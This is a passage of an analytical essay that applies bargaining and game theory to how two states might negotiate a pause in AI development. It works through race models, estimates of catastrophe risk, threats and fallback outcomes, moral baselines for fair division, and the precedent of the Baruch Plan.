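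The opposite problem arises if racing is very dangerous. Gan's simulation of AI development gives an 80% chance of catastrophe if both states race, double the figure in the payoff table. At that level of risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower would have no reason to fear detection. Safety research during the pause makes restarting less dangerous, so the leader's threat to restart becomes believable after about six months. In this case, the pause holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

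After a failed pause, the states would resume the race with more chips and, if they had used the time well, safer methods. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month mutual pause with safety research cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%. This assumes that the first state to finish also ends the danger from its rival's AI. If it does not, even a 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance. The payoffs from racing could therefore be quite different after a pause, but Gan's game holds them fixed.

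### What a pause does to the split

Gan's main example gives both states equal control. A leader would probably win more than half of the control in a race, and a pause that froze the two states' positions would preserve that advantage. Suppose that the leader has 60% and the follower 40%. By Gan's formulas, a race is worth

The leader gets 0.6 × (1 + 0.6 × 4) − 0.8 = 1.24, and the follower gets 0.6 × (1 + 0.4 × 4) − 0.8 = 0.76.

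A pause that preserves the same shares is worth

The leader gets 0.9 × (1 + 0.6 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.86, and the follower gets 0.9 × (1 + 0.4 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.14.

The pause raises the total from 2 to 5, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. If the states can transfer value one for one, Nash's rule splits this gain of 3 equally, so each would get 1.5 more than in a race.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
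| Race | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| Pause that preserves the 60/40 shares | 2.86 | 2.14 |
| Equal gains measured from the race | 2.74 | 2.26 |

The freeze therefore favours the leader by 0.12. Both states save the same development costs, but the leader gains more from the lower risk of catastrophe because it has a larger stake to lose. To equalise the gains, the leader could pay the follower 0.12 or reduce its own share of control during the pause from 60% to about 57%.

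The leader would keep this advantage in later talks. Suppose the states next negotiate a deal worth 2 more, with the pause as their fallback. Splitting the 2 equally gives the leader 3.86 and the follower 3.14. Negotiating everything at once, with the race as their fallback, would have given them 3.74 and 3.26. A follower that agrees to a pause on existing terms and leaves the sharing for later therefore gives up some of its share. It would do better to ask for compensation when it signs the pause.

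The leader has a reason to compensate the follower, whose smaller gain makes it more tempted to cheat. Gan calculates that with 60/40 shares the pause can be sustained only until month 2.9. If compensation left each with a gain of 1.5, the same method gives a little over 11 months.

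## Is the no-deal outcome a shared catastrophe from uncontrolled AI?

A pause is worth making concessions for because a race might end in a disaster that harms both states. If failed talks lead to such a disaster, the leader gains nothing from winning the race. In the 100-unit example, each state would lose 100 units, so the two would divide the gains from a deal equally.

But if talks failed, each government would choose whether to keep building AI, and a catastrophe would follow only if something then went wrong. Catastrophe is therefore one way a race could end, with some probability *p*, and the equal split applies only if *p* is 1. *Against racing to AGI* makes the weaker claim that racing would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe and make technical safety research less likely to succeed. The negotiators need to know how large *p* is.

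### How likely is a catastrophe?

Several estimates start from the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Aarne and Petrie used for their risk threshold. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 respondents gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their mean answer was 16.2%, far above the median of 5%, because some gave very high answers.

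Roussel and colleagues chose their 15% figure from a range of survey results. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers in the 2023 survey estimated at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%.

These answers are not estimates of *p*, because they also cover cases where states cooperate. Few people have estimated the risk if states do not cooperate. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, without a time limit or a stated condition.

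In the AI Futures Project's worked example, a full-speed race to develop AI has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The risk falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate the danger from each company's AI and the government caps that danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses these numbers as inputs to his model but describes them as judgements. He also runs the model with a full-speed risk of 25%.

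Estimates also depend on who answers. People at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, about three times the researchers' mean, though they had chosen to attend and their question was worded slightly differently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the survey question. Almost all the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause, but their agreement is weak evidence about the risk because they learned from overlapping collections of human writing.

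Estimates of catastrophe are higher when the term is defined more broadly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of them each more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and two large economies could absorb that and keep racing.

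The evidence does not narrow *p* much. A government could cite respectable sources for 5% or for 75%.

### Why equal losses cancel

Suppose that the leader gets *a* from a race that ends safely and the follower gets *b*, and that a catastrophe costs each state *L*. Their no-deal payoffs are

leader: (1 − *p*)*a* − *pL*, follower: (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL*.

With equal bargaining weights, the split depends only on the difference between these payoffs. That difference is (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*), because the two *pL* terms cancel. In the 100-unit example, *a* − *b* is 30, so the leader's share is 50 + 15(1 − *p*).

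| Chance of catastrophe | Leader's no-deal payoff | Follower's no-deal payoff | Gains from agreement | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 15 | 40 | 65 |
| 20% | 16 | −8 | 92 | 62 |
| 40% | −13 | −31 | 144 | 59 |
| 75% | −63.75 | −71.25 | 235 | 53.75 |
| 100% | −100 | −100 | 300 | 50 |

The leader's advantage shrinks because it benefits from winning only if the race ends safely. The size of the catastrophe does not affect the split. If each state lost 1,000 units in a catastrophe instead of 100, a 20% risk would raise the gains from agreement from 92 units to 452, but the leader would still get 62. The two states could therefore disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be for both of them and still agree on how to divide the deal. If their bargaining weights were unequal, the split would depend on the size of the catastrophe.

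The table assumes that a deal removes the danger entirely. If some risk *q* remains under the deal, the leader's advantage over an equal split is 15 × (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). If the deal cut the risk from 75% to 40%, as in the AI Futures Project's example, the leader would get about 56 units. A deal that shared income but did nothing about safety would leave *q* equal to *p*, and the leader would get 65, as if there were no danger. The risk of catastrophe therefore helps the follower only to the extent that the deal reduces it.

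### When one state has more to lose

One state might lose more than the other in a catastrophe. If the leader's loss is *L*₁ and the follower's is *L*₂, the leader's share falls by *p*(*L*₁ − *L*₂)/2. The next table shows the leader's share when one state would lose 150 units and the other 100.

| | 20% chance of catastrophe | 40% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both lose 100 | 62 | 59 |
| Leader loses 150 | 57 | 49 |
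| Follower loses 150 | 67 | 69 |

In the last row, the leader's share rises with the risk. This happens whenever the follower would lose over 30 units more than the leader in a catastrophe, because the follower's extra loss then outweighs the leader's reduced chance of enjoying a victory.

Losses could differ between states. Abraham and colleagues mention that one country might be better able to shift the risks of AI onto others. A disaster short of extinction, such as the collapse of power grids or financial markets, would probably do more harm to the state that relied more on AI. Even if the disaster killed everyone, the losses could differ under Nash's rule, which compares what each state would give up to avoid it. A richer state might be willing to give up more.

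A small percentage difference between the two sides' losses matters more when the disaster is larger. If a catastrophe cost the follower 10,000 units and the leader 1% more, the leader would lose an extra 100 units, and at a 20% risk its share would fall by 10 units. Treating roughly equal losses as cancelling is therefore a good approximation for moderate disasters, but for the worst ones it works only if the losses are almost exactly equal.

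### Does a shared danger stop the race?

Shared losses also cancel in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a model of the decision to race by the finance researcher David Tan. He released a first version in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Two states are each able to deploy AGI, at a cost *I*. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the state that deploys first gets most of a prize worth *V*, and the other gets a fraction *S*, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If it is unsafe, both states lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are

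first to deploy: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

A state deploys when being first is worth more than being second. The catastrophe term is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and the state deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose deployment costs 10 units, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the second state gets nothing. The table shows how large the prize must be for each of three conditions to hold.

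| Loss to each state from a catastrophe | A state deploys to avoid coming second | The first state expects to gain overall | The two states together expect to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

If the prize is worth 30 units and each state would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, a state expects to lose 6 units by deploying but 20 if its rival deploys first, so it deploys. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a state deploys despite expecting a loss. The range grows with the size of the catastrophe, because a worse catastrophe increases the expected loss from deploying without making either state more cautious.

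Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first survives. Only the attacker runs the added risk of destruction, so a more destructive war makes an attack less attractive. In the AGI race, a state that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, a high enough risk makes restraint stable. If a country's rival holds back, the country can avoid the shared cost, *c*, by holding back too. It does so if *c* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), the amount accelerating would add to its expected winnings. The cost cancels out of the country's decision only when the rival accelerates, as in Tan's model.

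The two models therefore differ on what happens if a state waits. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy. In the example with a prize of 30, each state would get 0 if neither deployed, which is better than −6 or −20, but Tan's comparison does not include that possibility. He says that his model describes a race already under way, while Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before it starts.

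Both could be right at different times, because restraint is easier to sustain while AGI is still far off. Tan himself expects that reliable monitoring could keep the race stable while the rival is far from deployment. As AGI gets close, though, a lagging state that sees its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) get both results from one model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk rises with the size of the gap. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, they might race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms slow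 down so that safety knowledge can catch up.

Unlike in Tan, a firm's restraint can reduce the danger. The danger depends on the most advanced system in existence, so if the leader pauses, the danger stops growing, at least until the follower catches up. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments could probably hide a military project for longer than a company could hide a product.

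If both states thought a race would almost certainly destroy them, and each could see what the other was doing, they might stop without a deal. The no-deal outcome would then be closer to a frozen status quo than to a shared catastrophe. Failed talks would probably lead to catastrophe only if the danger is high and the states race anyway, because they cannot see each other's progress, do not believe the danger is high, or think it is too late for restraint to help.

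Gan's model of competing AI companies gives another reason why they might race anyway. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys them all, but each company considers only how its speed affects its own losses. With three companies and a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed, the race takes 18 months. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would take 69 months, and the risk would fall to about 4%. A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

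Tan thinks that sharing the prize would help, because coming first would matter less if the state that came second were sure of a larger share. In the example with a loss of 100, the second state would have to get 40% of the prize for the deployment threshold to rise from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which the two states together expect to gain. A deal that divided the gains from AI could therefore reduce the danger as well as the inequality, provided that the winner could not go back on it.

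### When the states disagree about the danger

In Tan's main model, both states think an AGI would be equally safe whoever built it. He also considers a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose, in the same example, that it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%. Letting the rival go first would then add 10 percentage points to the risk of losing 100 units. Avoiding that is worth 10 units, as much as deployment costs, so the state would deploy first even for a prize worth nothing. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it wants to be first. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race and might speed it up.

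Differing beliefs about the danger also change how states divide the gains from a deal. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both assume that the two states see the danger the same way, and leave disagreement to future work. Suppose each state would lose 100 units in a catastrophe and a deal removes the risk, but the states disagree about the chance of a catastrophe in a race. Each calculates its no-deal payoff from its own belief. A leader that puts the chance at 5% expects 0.95 × 45 − 0.05 × 100 = 37.75 units from a race, and a follower that puts it at 40% expects 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 100 = −31 units.

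| Leader's estimate of the risk | Follower's estimate of the risk | Leader's no-deal payoff | Follower's no-deal payoff | Leader's share | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 37.75 | 9.25 | 64 | 36 |
| 5% | 40% | 37.75 | −31 | 84 | 16 |
| 40% | 5% | −13 | 9.25 | 39 | 61 |
| 40% | 40% | −13 | −31 | 59 | 41 |

The more frightened state gets less than it would if both states shared either estimate. The follower gets 36 units if both think the risk is 5% and 41 if both think it is 40%, but only 16 if it thinks the risk is 40% and the leader thinks it is 5%. The calmer state benefits from its lower estimate even if that estimate is wrong. If the risk is 40%, a leader that believes it is 5% gets 25 units more than a leader that knows the true risk.

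The size of the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the split, because the two states multiply it by different probabilities. If each would lose 1,000 units, and the leader put the risk at 5% and the follower at 40%, the split would be about 242 to −142. The follower would have to hand over all the gains from the deal plus 142 units of what it already had. It might not have that much, and any government would struggle to defend such a treaty at home. This is a reason to doubt the formula when the two states' risk estimates are far apart and the possible loss is very large.

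Roussel and colleagues see rising public concern as a reason to expect a moratorium. Bargaining theory suggests that it also matters which state's concern rises. If the follower's estimate goes from 5% to 40% while the leader's stays at 5%, the gains from agreement rise from 53 units to about 93, but the follower's share falls from 36 to 16. A government that warns its own public without persuading its rival could therefore make an agreement more likely but get worse terms.

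These splits assume that each state knows what the other believes and that the beliefs are sincere, but both assumptions are doubtful. A follower that privately puts the risk at 40% could claim to put it at 5%. If the leader believed this, the follower would get 36 units instead of 16. The leader has the same reason to understate the risk. Van Damme and Lang's result on secret no-deal payoffs suggests that a state that expects such bluffing has little reason to accept a smaller share just because the other claims to see little risk.

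A state might judge how much its rival fears uncontrolled AI by what the rival does, such as how much it spends on safety or whether it delays risky systems. Fear may be harder to hide in a country with open debate. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans thought that AI poses risks to humanity. A Chinese negotiator could read that poll, but it does not show what an American president believes.

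If the states' beliefs were sincere and each knew the other's, those beliefs might move closer together. A leader that learned its rival's experts put the risk at 40% would have reason to ask what evidence they had, and the follower would have reason to ask why the leader was less worried. If both settled on 20%, the split would be 62/38. Sharing safety research before the talks could help whichever state was more worried, as long as the research persuaded the other side.

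The frightened state's weakness also depends on its having no better choice than the race. If the follower thinks the chance of catastrophe is above about 22%, it expects to do worse in a race than in the war of the 100-unit example, assuming an attack would stop the leader's project and the danger with it. It would rather attack, like a follower that expects certain defeat. If the leader knew this, the no-deal outcome would be a war or a standstill, and the follower would get 55 or 45 units instead of 16.

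## Can a state improve its fallback by making threats, and should threats count?

Even a follower that would rather race than attack could threaten an attack to try to get a larger share. Nash's 1950 bargaining theory doesn't account for such a threat, because it takes the no-deal payoffs as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) lets the parties choose threats that determine those payoffs.

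### Nash's threat game

In the 1953 version, each party first decides what it will do if there is no deal, and it cannot change this plan later. The parties then learn each other's plans, and each names the payoff it wants. If some deal can satisfy both demands, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise both carry out their plans.

Many pairs of demands would use up the whole value of a deal, and under any of them neither party would want to change its own demand. Nash singles out one pair by assuming that the parties are slightly unsure which deals are possible. As this uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the demands approach the Nash bargaining solution, with each party's gain measured from the payoffs that the two plans would produce. Nash (1950) had already outlined this approach in a RAND paper with the same title, along with a second approach that derives the solution from general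 conditions.

When the states can transfer value one for one, the split depends only on the leader's no-deal payoff minus the follower's. One state's gain in the final split is the other's loss, so the leader wants a plan that makes this difference as large as possible and the follower wants one that makes it as small as possible.

Suppose the leader can plan either to race or to strike the follower's AI projects, and the follower can plan either to race or to sabotage the leader's. In the illustrative payoffs below, the first row is the race from the 100-unit example and the last row is the war.

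| Leader's plan | Follower's plan | Leader's no-deal payoff | Follower's no-deal payoff | Leader's share | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Race | 45 | 15 | 65 | 35 |
| Race | Sabotage | 20 | 5 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Strike | Race | 10 | −30 | 70 | 30 |
| Strike | Sabotage | −20 | −10 | 45 | 55 |

If neither state can commit itself, each will do whatever suits it best once the talks have failed. Whatever the follower does, the leader gets more from racing than from striking, so it would race. The follower would then get 15 from racing and 5 from sabotage, so it would race too. With racing by both as the no-deal outcome, the split is 65/35.

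If both states can commit to their plans, they choose them for their effect on the last two columns. The follower does better by planning sabotage, which gives it 42.5 instead of 35 if the leader plans to race and 55 instead of 30 if the leader plans to strike. The leader expects this and plans to race, which gives it 57.5 instead of 45. The follower gains 7.5 units from its threat and never has to carry it out if the talks succeed.

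If the follower carried out the sabotage, it would lose 10 units and the leader would lose 25. With equal bargaining weights, the threat gains the follower half of the difference, or 7.5 units. A threat therefore improves a state's share under equal weights only if it would hurt the rival more than the state itself. If the leader protected its data centres well enough to keep its own loss below 10 units, the threat would not help the follower, even though sabotage would still do some damage. Threats also help a weak bargainer less. With a weight of 0.4, the follower gains only 4 units from this threat, and with a weight below about 0.29 it would lose by making it.

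According to Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, the main theories of bargaining with threats, including those of Nash, John Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, give the same answer when two fully informed parties can transfer value. Kalai and Kalai split such a game into a cooperative part, which the parties share equally, and a competitive part, in which one gains what the other loses. When the leader races and the follower sabotages, the payoffs of 20 and 5 consist of 12.5 for each state plus 7.5 that the leader wins from the follower. A deal raises the cooperative part to 50 each and does not change the competitive part, so the leader gets 57.5.

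### Would the leader believe the threat?

If the talks failed, carrying out the threat would cut the follower's payoff from 15 to 5. The leader can see this, so it may expect the follower to race instead. Nash's game avoids the problem by assuming that each party must follow its plan.

A threat still helps the follower a little when the leader doubts it. If the leader thinks there is a 50% chance of sabotage, the expected difference between the no-deal payoffs falls from 30 to 22.5 units, and the follower gets 38.75 units instead of 35.

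In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014), the political scientist Branislav Slantchev says that a state can make a threat more believable by reducing its own freedom of action, changing its future payoffs or manipulating risk.

The economist Thomas Schelling made the first of these famous. According to the background paper for his Nobel Prize (2005), he studied tactics that Nash's theory leaves out, including ways to gain by making one's own options worse. For example, a general may burn the bridges behind his troops to show the enemy that the troops will not retreat. The owners of a firm may do better if the manager they send to negotiate has limited powers.

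The follower could give a sabotage unit standing orders to attack if the talks failed. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats an agent with irreversible instructions as a commitment device. But governments can usually cancel their own orders, and the leader would know that. The follower would also struggle to prove the unit's ability without helping the leader block the attack.

The second method is to make backing down worse for the follower than carrying out the threat. If the follower's government announced the threat publicly, failing to act might embarrass it at home and weaken it in later negotiations. In the example, this damage would have to exceed 10 units, because carrying out the sabotage would leave the follower 10 units worse off. A government that expects to bargain with the leader for decades might well value its reputation that highly.

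The third method is to threaten a risk of sabotage instead of certain sabotage. Schelling (1980) has chapters on choosing threats at random and on threats that leave something to chance. Suppose the follower put hackers into the leader's networks, and a failure of the talks would bring a one-in-five chance of a crisis leading to full sabotage. The follower would expect to lose 2 units from a failure instead of 10, so the leader might find the threat easier to believe. But the follower's share of a deal would rise by only 1.5 units.

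Some threats are credible without commitment. If the follower expected less than 5 units from a race, it would prefer sabotage anyway. The proposal for deterrence by sabotage relies on such threats, since it assumes that states would rather disable a rival's project than let the rival win.

Slantchev also rejects the common argument that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the state making it. A state might give up 5 units to avoid losing 25, even if carrying out the threat would cost its rival 40. This doesn't contradict Nash's theory, which addresses a different question. In Nash's game, both sides can make threats and then bargain over the whole deal, so the rival would gain nothing from such a threat.

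Commitments are also dangerous. Suppose the talks would certainly succeed without the threat, giving the follower 35 units. With the threat, the follower gets 42.5 units if they succeed and 5 if they fail. The threat is worth making only if the chance of failure stays below 20%. If the talks failed, the two states would have 25 units between them, compared with 60 if both had raced.

### Buchanan's baseline and Gauthier's

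A mediator who believed the follower's threat might still refuse to reward it with 7.5 units. Philosophers who derive morality or the state from an imagined contract also have to choose where the bargaining starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy equates their "initial situation" with the no-agreement position in bargaining theory.

In 1975 the economist James Buchanan argued that bargaining should start from whatever balance conflict would produce. He imagines two people and one scarce good, which falls from the sky on each of them. Each tries to take the other's supply and defend his own until further effort would no longer be worthwhile. Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution. Both would be better off if they stopped fighting, and their agreement to do so creates the first property rights. He sees no reason to assume that they start as equals. In one of his examples,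 conflict leaves them with payoffs of 9 and 2, while an agreement gives them 19 and 7.

In the two-by-two example, Buchanan's baseline is the race, because neither state would gain by changing its plan alone. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, explains that Nash's baseline is what would happen if both parties carried out their most effective threats, whereas Buchanan's includes only the coercion that the parties would find worthwhile. The follower would not find sabotage worthwhile, so Buchanan's baseline gives 65/35.

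The philosopher David Gauthier (1986) rejects both baselines. He argues that no party should enter the bargain with an advantage it gained by making another worse off. He calls this condition the proviso, after John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others. Lehning points out in *Right Constraints?* that Gauthier thinks a fair procedure gives an impartial result only if it starts from an impartial position. For Gauthier, the parties therefore already have rights when they start bargaining, whereas Buchanan thinks the bargain creates them.

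To apply the proviso, one compares a party's position with what it could expect if the other party did not exist. Torek repeats Gauthier's example of someone who dumps waste in a river upstream of another person. This harms the person downstream, but if the two have no other interaction, the polluter does not break the proviso, because he is no better off than he would be if nobody lived downstream. The proviso also lets people harm others when they cannot otherwise avoid becoming worse off themselves.

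Gauthier would therefore let each state count what it could achieve by developing AI for its own purposes, but nothing it took from its rival. Suppose 5 of the leader's 45 units from a race come from the follower, perhaps because the leader takes over some of the follower's markets. Without this transfer, the payoffs would be 40 and 20, and the split would be 60/40. Refusing to sell the follower chips seems to pass Gauthier's test, because the follower could not buy the leader's chips if the leader did not exist, but pressing other countries not to sell it chips seems to fail.

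Neither writer discussed AI, so applying their standards to the four candidates takes some judgement.

| No-deal outcome | Does it fit Buchanan's standard? | Does it fit Gauthier's standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes, if neither state would slow down alone | Only without what each state wins by harming the other |
| War | Only if a state would really start one | No, although a state may defend itself |
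| Frozen status quo | Only if both states would keep to it without a deal | Only if neither state reached its position at the other's expense |
| Shared catastrophe | As one possible result of a race | As a risk that a state would run even without a rival, but not as a threat |

Self-defence is the hardest case for Gauthier's standard. A race might expose the follower to conquest or uncontrolled AI, dangers the leader would not pose if it did not exist. The follower could argue that the proviso allows it to sabotage the leader's most dangerous projects. But it could not use the same sabotage to demand a larger share of the income from AI.

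### Objections to the two standards

Buchanan's standard rewards people for being good at taking things. An Econlib review of his book notes that others may have to buy off people who are better at predation than at production. The standard even covers a contract in which the weak work for the strong and keep slightly more than they could secure in a fight. Buchanan includes this case to keep his theory general, but a theory that can describe slavery as an agreement is a poor guide to fairness.

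Gauthier objects that keeping such agreements would be irrational. The stronger party can only threaten a return to conflict, which would benefit nobody, so the weaker party has no reason to go on paying. Paying also encourages other people to take things in order to be paid to stop. The second point applies readily to AI, because if the follower received 7.5 units for not sabotaging the leader, other states would have a reason to train saboteurs. The first point is weaker there, because a state that expects to win a race may do better by returning to it.

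Gauthier adds that agreements without the proviso tend to be unstable, partly because they depend on differences in technology. An AI treaty based on the states' positions in a race would depend on those differences more than most agreements do. In Econlib's account, Buchanan expects the parties to keep renegotiating as their prospects in a conflict change. A leading state that lost its advantage would then have to accept a smaller share.

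Torek objects that Gauthier's proviso protects much less than Gauthier thinks. In Buchanan's example, Gauthier would let each person keep whatever falls on him. But if the first person did not exist, the good that now falls on him would land on the ground, and the second would pick it up. Taking it gives the second person only what he would have had alone, so the proviso allows it. Similarly, Torek argues, someone who has to farm poorer land because a neighbour took the best may claim enough of the neighbour's harvest to make up the difference.

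The leader's AI also depends on scarce resources, including researchers and factories that make advanced chips. If the leader did not exist, the follower could have more of both, and on Torek's reading it might claim compensation. But many of those chips would not exist without the leader's companies, so nobody could confidently work out what the follower would have.

In *Bargaining for Justice*, Hardin (2009) calls Gauthier's theory partial because it covers only the gains from cooperation, not what people could have produced without cooperating. A poor country would still be poor after a fair division of the gains, unless the gains were very large.

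There is also no authority to enforce Gauthier's standard between states. This matters little in the 100-unit example, because the 60/40 split gives both states more than the 45 and 15 units they expect from a race. But if inspections reduced the total value of the deal to 65 units, an even split of the gains over Gauthier's baseline of 40 and 20 would give the leader only 42.5 units. That is less than it expects from a race, so it would refuse. Buchanan's baseline gives both states a reason to sign whenever a deal is worth more in total than a race.

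### How the rule affects spending on arms

States have to pay for the weapons that make threats possible, even if they never carry the threats out. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) ask whether some ways of dividing a disputed resource lead to less spending on arms than others.

In a model by Anbarci and colleagues, two parties claim the same land. Each first splits its labour between producing goods and making guns, which improve its chance of winning a fight. The parties then divide the land by a rule that both already know, using the expected results of a fight as their no-deal payoffs. Anbarci and colleagues compare the equal-gains rule with an equal-sacrifice rule, under which each party falls equally far short of the most it could get, meaning what would be left if its rival received only its no-deal payoff. They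 also consider the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which is between the two.

When the two parties are identical, they make the most guns under the equal-gains rule and the fewest under the equal-sacrifice rule. Each party always ends up with half of the land, so the guns only reduce the labour left for producing goods. Both parties are therefore best off under equal sacrifice.

Suppose two identical states divide 100 units, and each values its share at the square root of the number of units it gets. Without a deal, each would get a payoff of 5. One state then buys weapons that raise its no-deal payoff to 6 and cut its rival's to 4.

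| Rule | Share of the state that armed | Rival's share | Units gained by arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 64 | 36 | 14 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61 | 39 | 11 |
| Equal sacrifice | 58 | 42 | 8 |

If the weapons cost 10 units, the state would buy them under the first two rules but not under the third. If both states bought them, neither would gain an advantage, and each would have 40 units left instead of 50.

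Anbarci and colleagues left Nash's rule out of their proof because it is hard to compare with the others, but in their simulations it behaved much like the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. In the example above it also gives about 61 units to the state that armed. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the model to parties that can trade and includes Nash's rule. According to that paper, at least one of the other rules can support peace without any arms if the gains from trade are large. Nash's rule always leads to some arming, and so does every other rule if the gains are small.

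These results may explain why diplomats condemn threats while their governments keep buying weapons. Anbarci and colleagues quote Article 9 of the Japanese constitution, which renounces the threat of force, and note that Japan has had self-defence forces since the 1950s. They suggest that a norm against threats can be useful even when every state arms, because it reduces how much an extra weapon helps a state in bargaining.

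The ranking of the rules holds for fairly similar parties. In a separate numerical study, Anbarci and colleagues found that only substantial differences between the parties upset the ranking, but that very unequal parties may not agree on which rule is best. The American lead in computing power might be too large for the ranking to apply to bargaining over AI.

The result also depends on each extra unit of land being worth less than the one before. If states valued each unit of income from AI equally, all three rules would give the same split, and switching rules would not change either state's arms spending. To reduce that spending, the states would have to agree to ignore certain threats altogether. In the two-by-two example, the ability to sabotage is worth 7.5 units to the follower, and protection against sabotage is worth the same to the leader. Together they could spend almost 15 units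 on a contest that produces nothing.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor similarly looks for kinder fallback strategies that would make the settlement depend less on threats, but regards the problem as open.

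## What did earlier negotiations treat as the no-deal outcome?

Unlike the players in Nash's threat game, governments that negotiated over atomic energy and the deep seabed did not know what would happen if the talks failed, and the two sides made different guesses.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, an American committee proposed in the Acheson–Lilienthal report that all countries give up nuclear weapons and place atomic energy under international control. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the proposal relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment. It concentrated on uranium because, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains, nobody can build an atomic bomb without it, however much they know.

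Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June, added penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would keep its bombs at first and reduce its stockpile in stages, each only after the matching stage of international control was working. Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention under which states would destroy all their atomic weapons, finished or unfinished, within three months. Baruch's plan gave control of nuclear production and research to an international authority, though the Soviet Union could expect other members to outvote it there. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), a Russian account, wrongly claims that the plan would have given the United States total control.

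The dispute over who should go first was also about the no-deal outcome, because each side proposed an order that would leave it better off if the agreement collapsed halfway. Under Baruch's stages, a collapse would have left the United States with its bombs, while the Soviet Union would already have opened its mines and laboratories to inspectors. Under Gromyko's convention, the United States would have destroyed its arsenal before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. Neither side made concessions in the six months after Baruch's speech, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

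How much the United States would lose without an agreement depended on how long its monopoly on the bomb would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen the project's science, had warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American research institute, reports that prominent officials increasingly felt the United States could and should keep its monopoly. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

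If each government believes the forecast that favors its own side, there may be no deal that both will accept. Suppose, for illustration, that an American monopoly on the bomb is worth 60 units to the United States and 10 to the Soviet Union, each country gets 25 once both have bombs, and both discount the future by 10% a year. A deal is worth 70 units to the two countries combined.

| Expected length of the monopoly | American no-deal payoff | Soviet no-deal payoff | Gains from agreement |
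|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect 4 years | 36 | 20 | 14 |
| Both expect 20 years | 55 | 12 | 3 |
| United States expects 20, Soviet Union expects 4 | 55 | 20 | −5 |

A deal is possible if the two governments share either forecast, but not if they disagree in this way.

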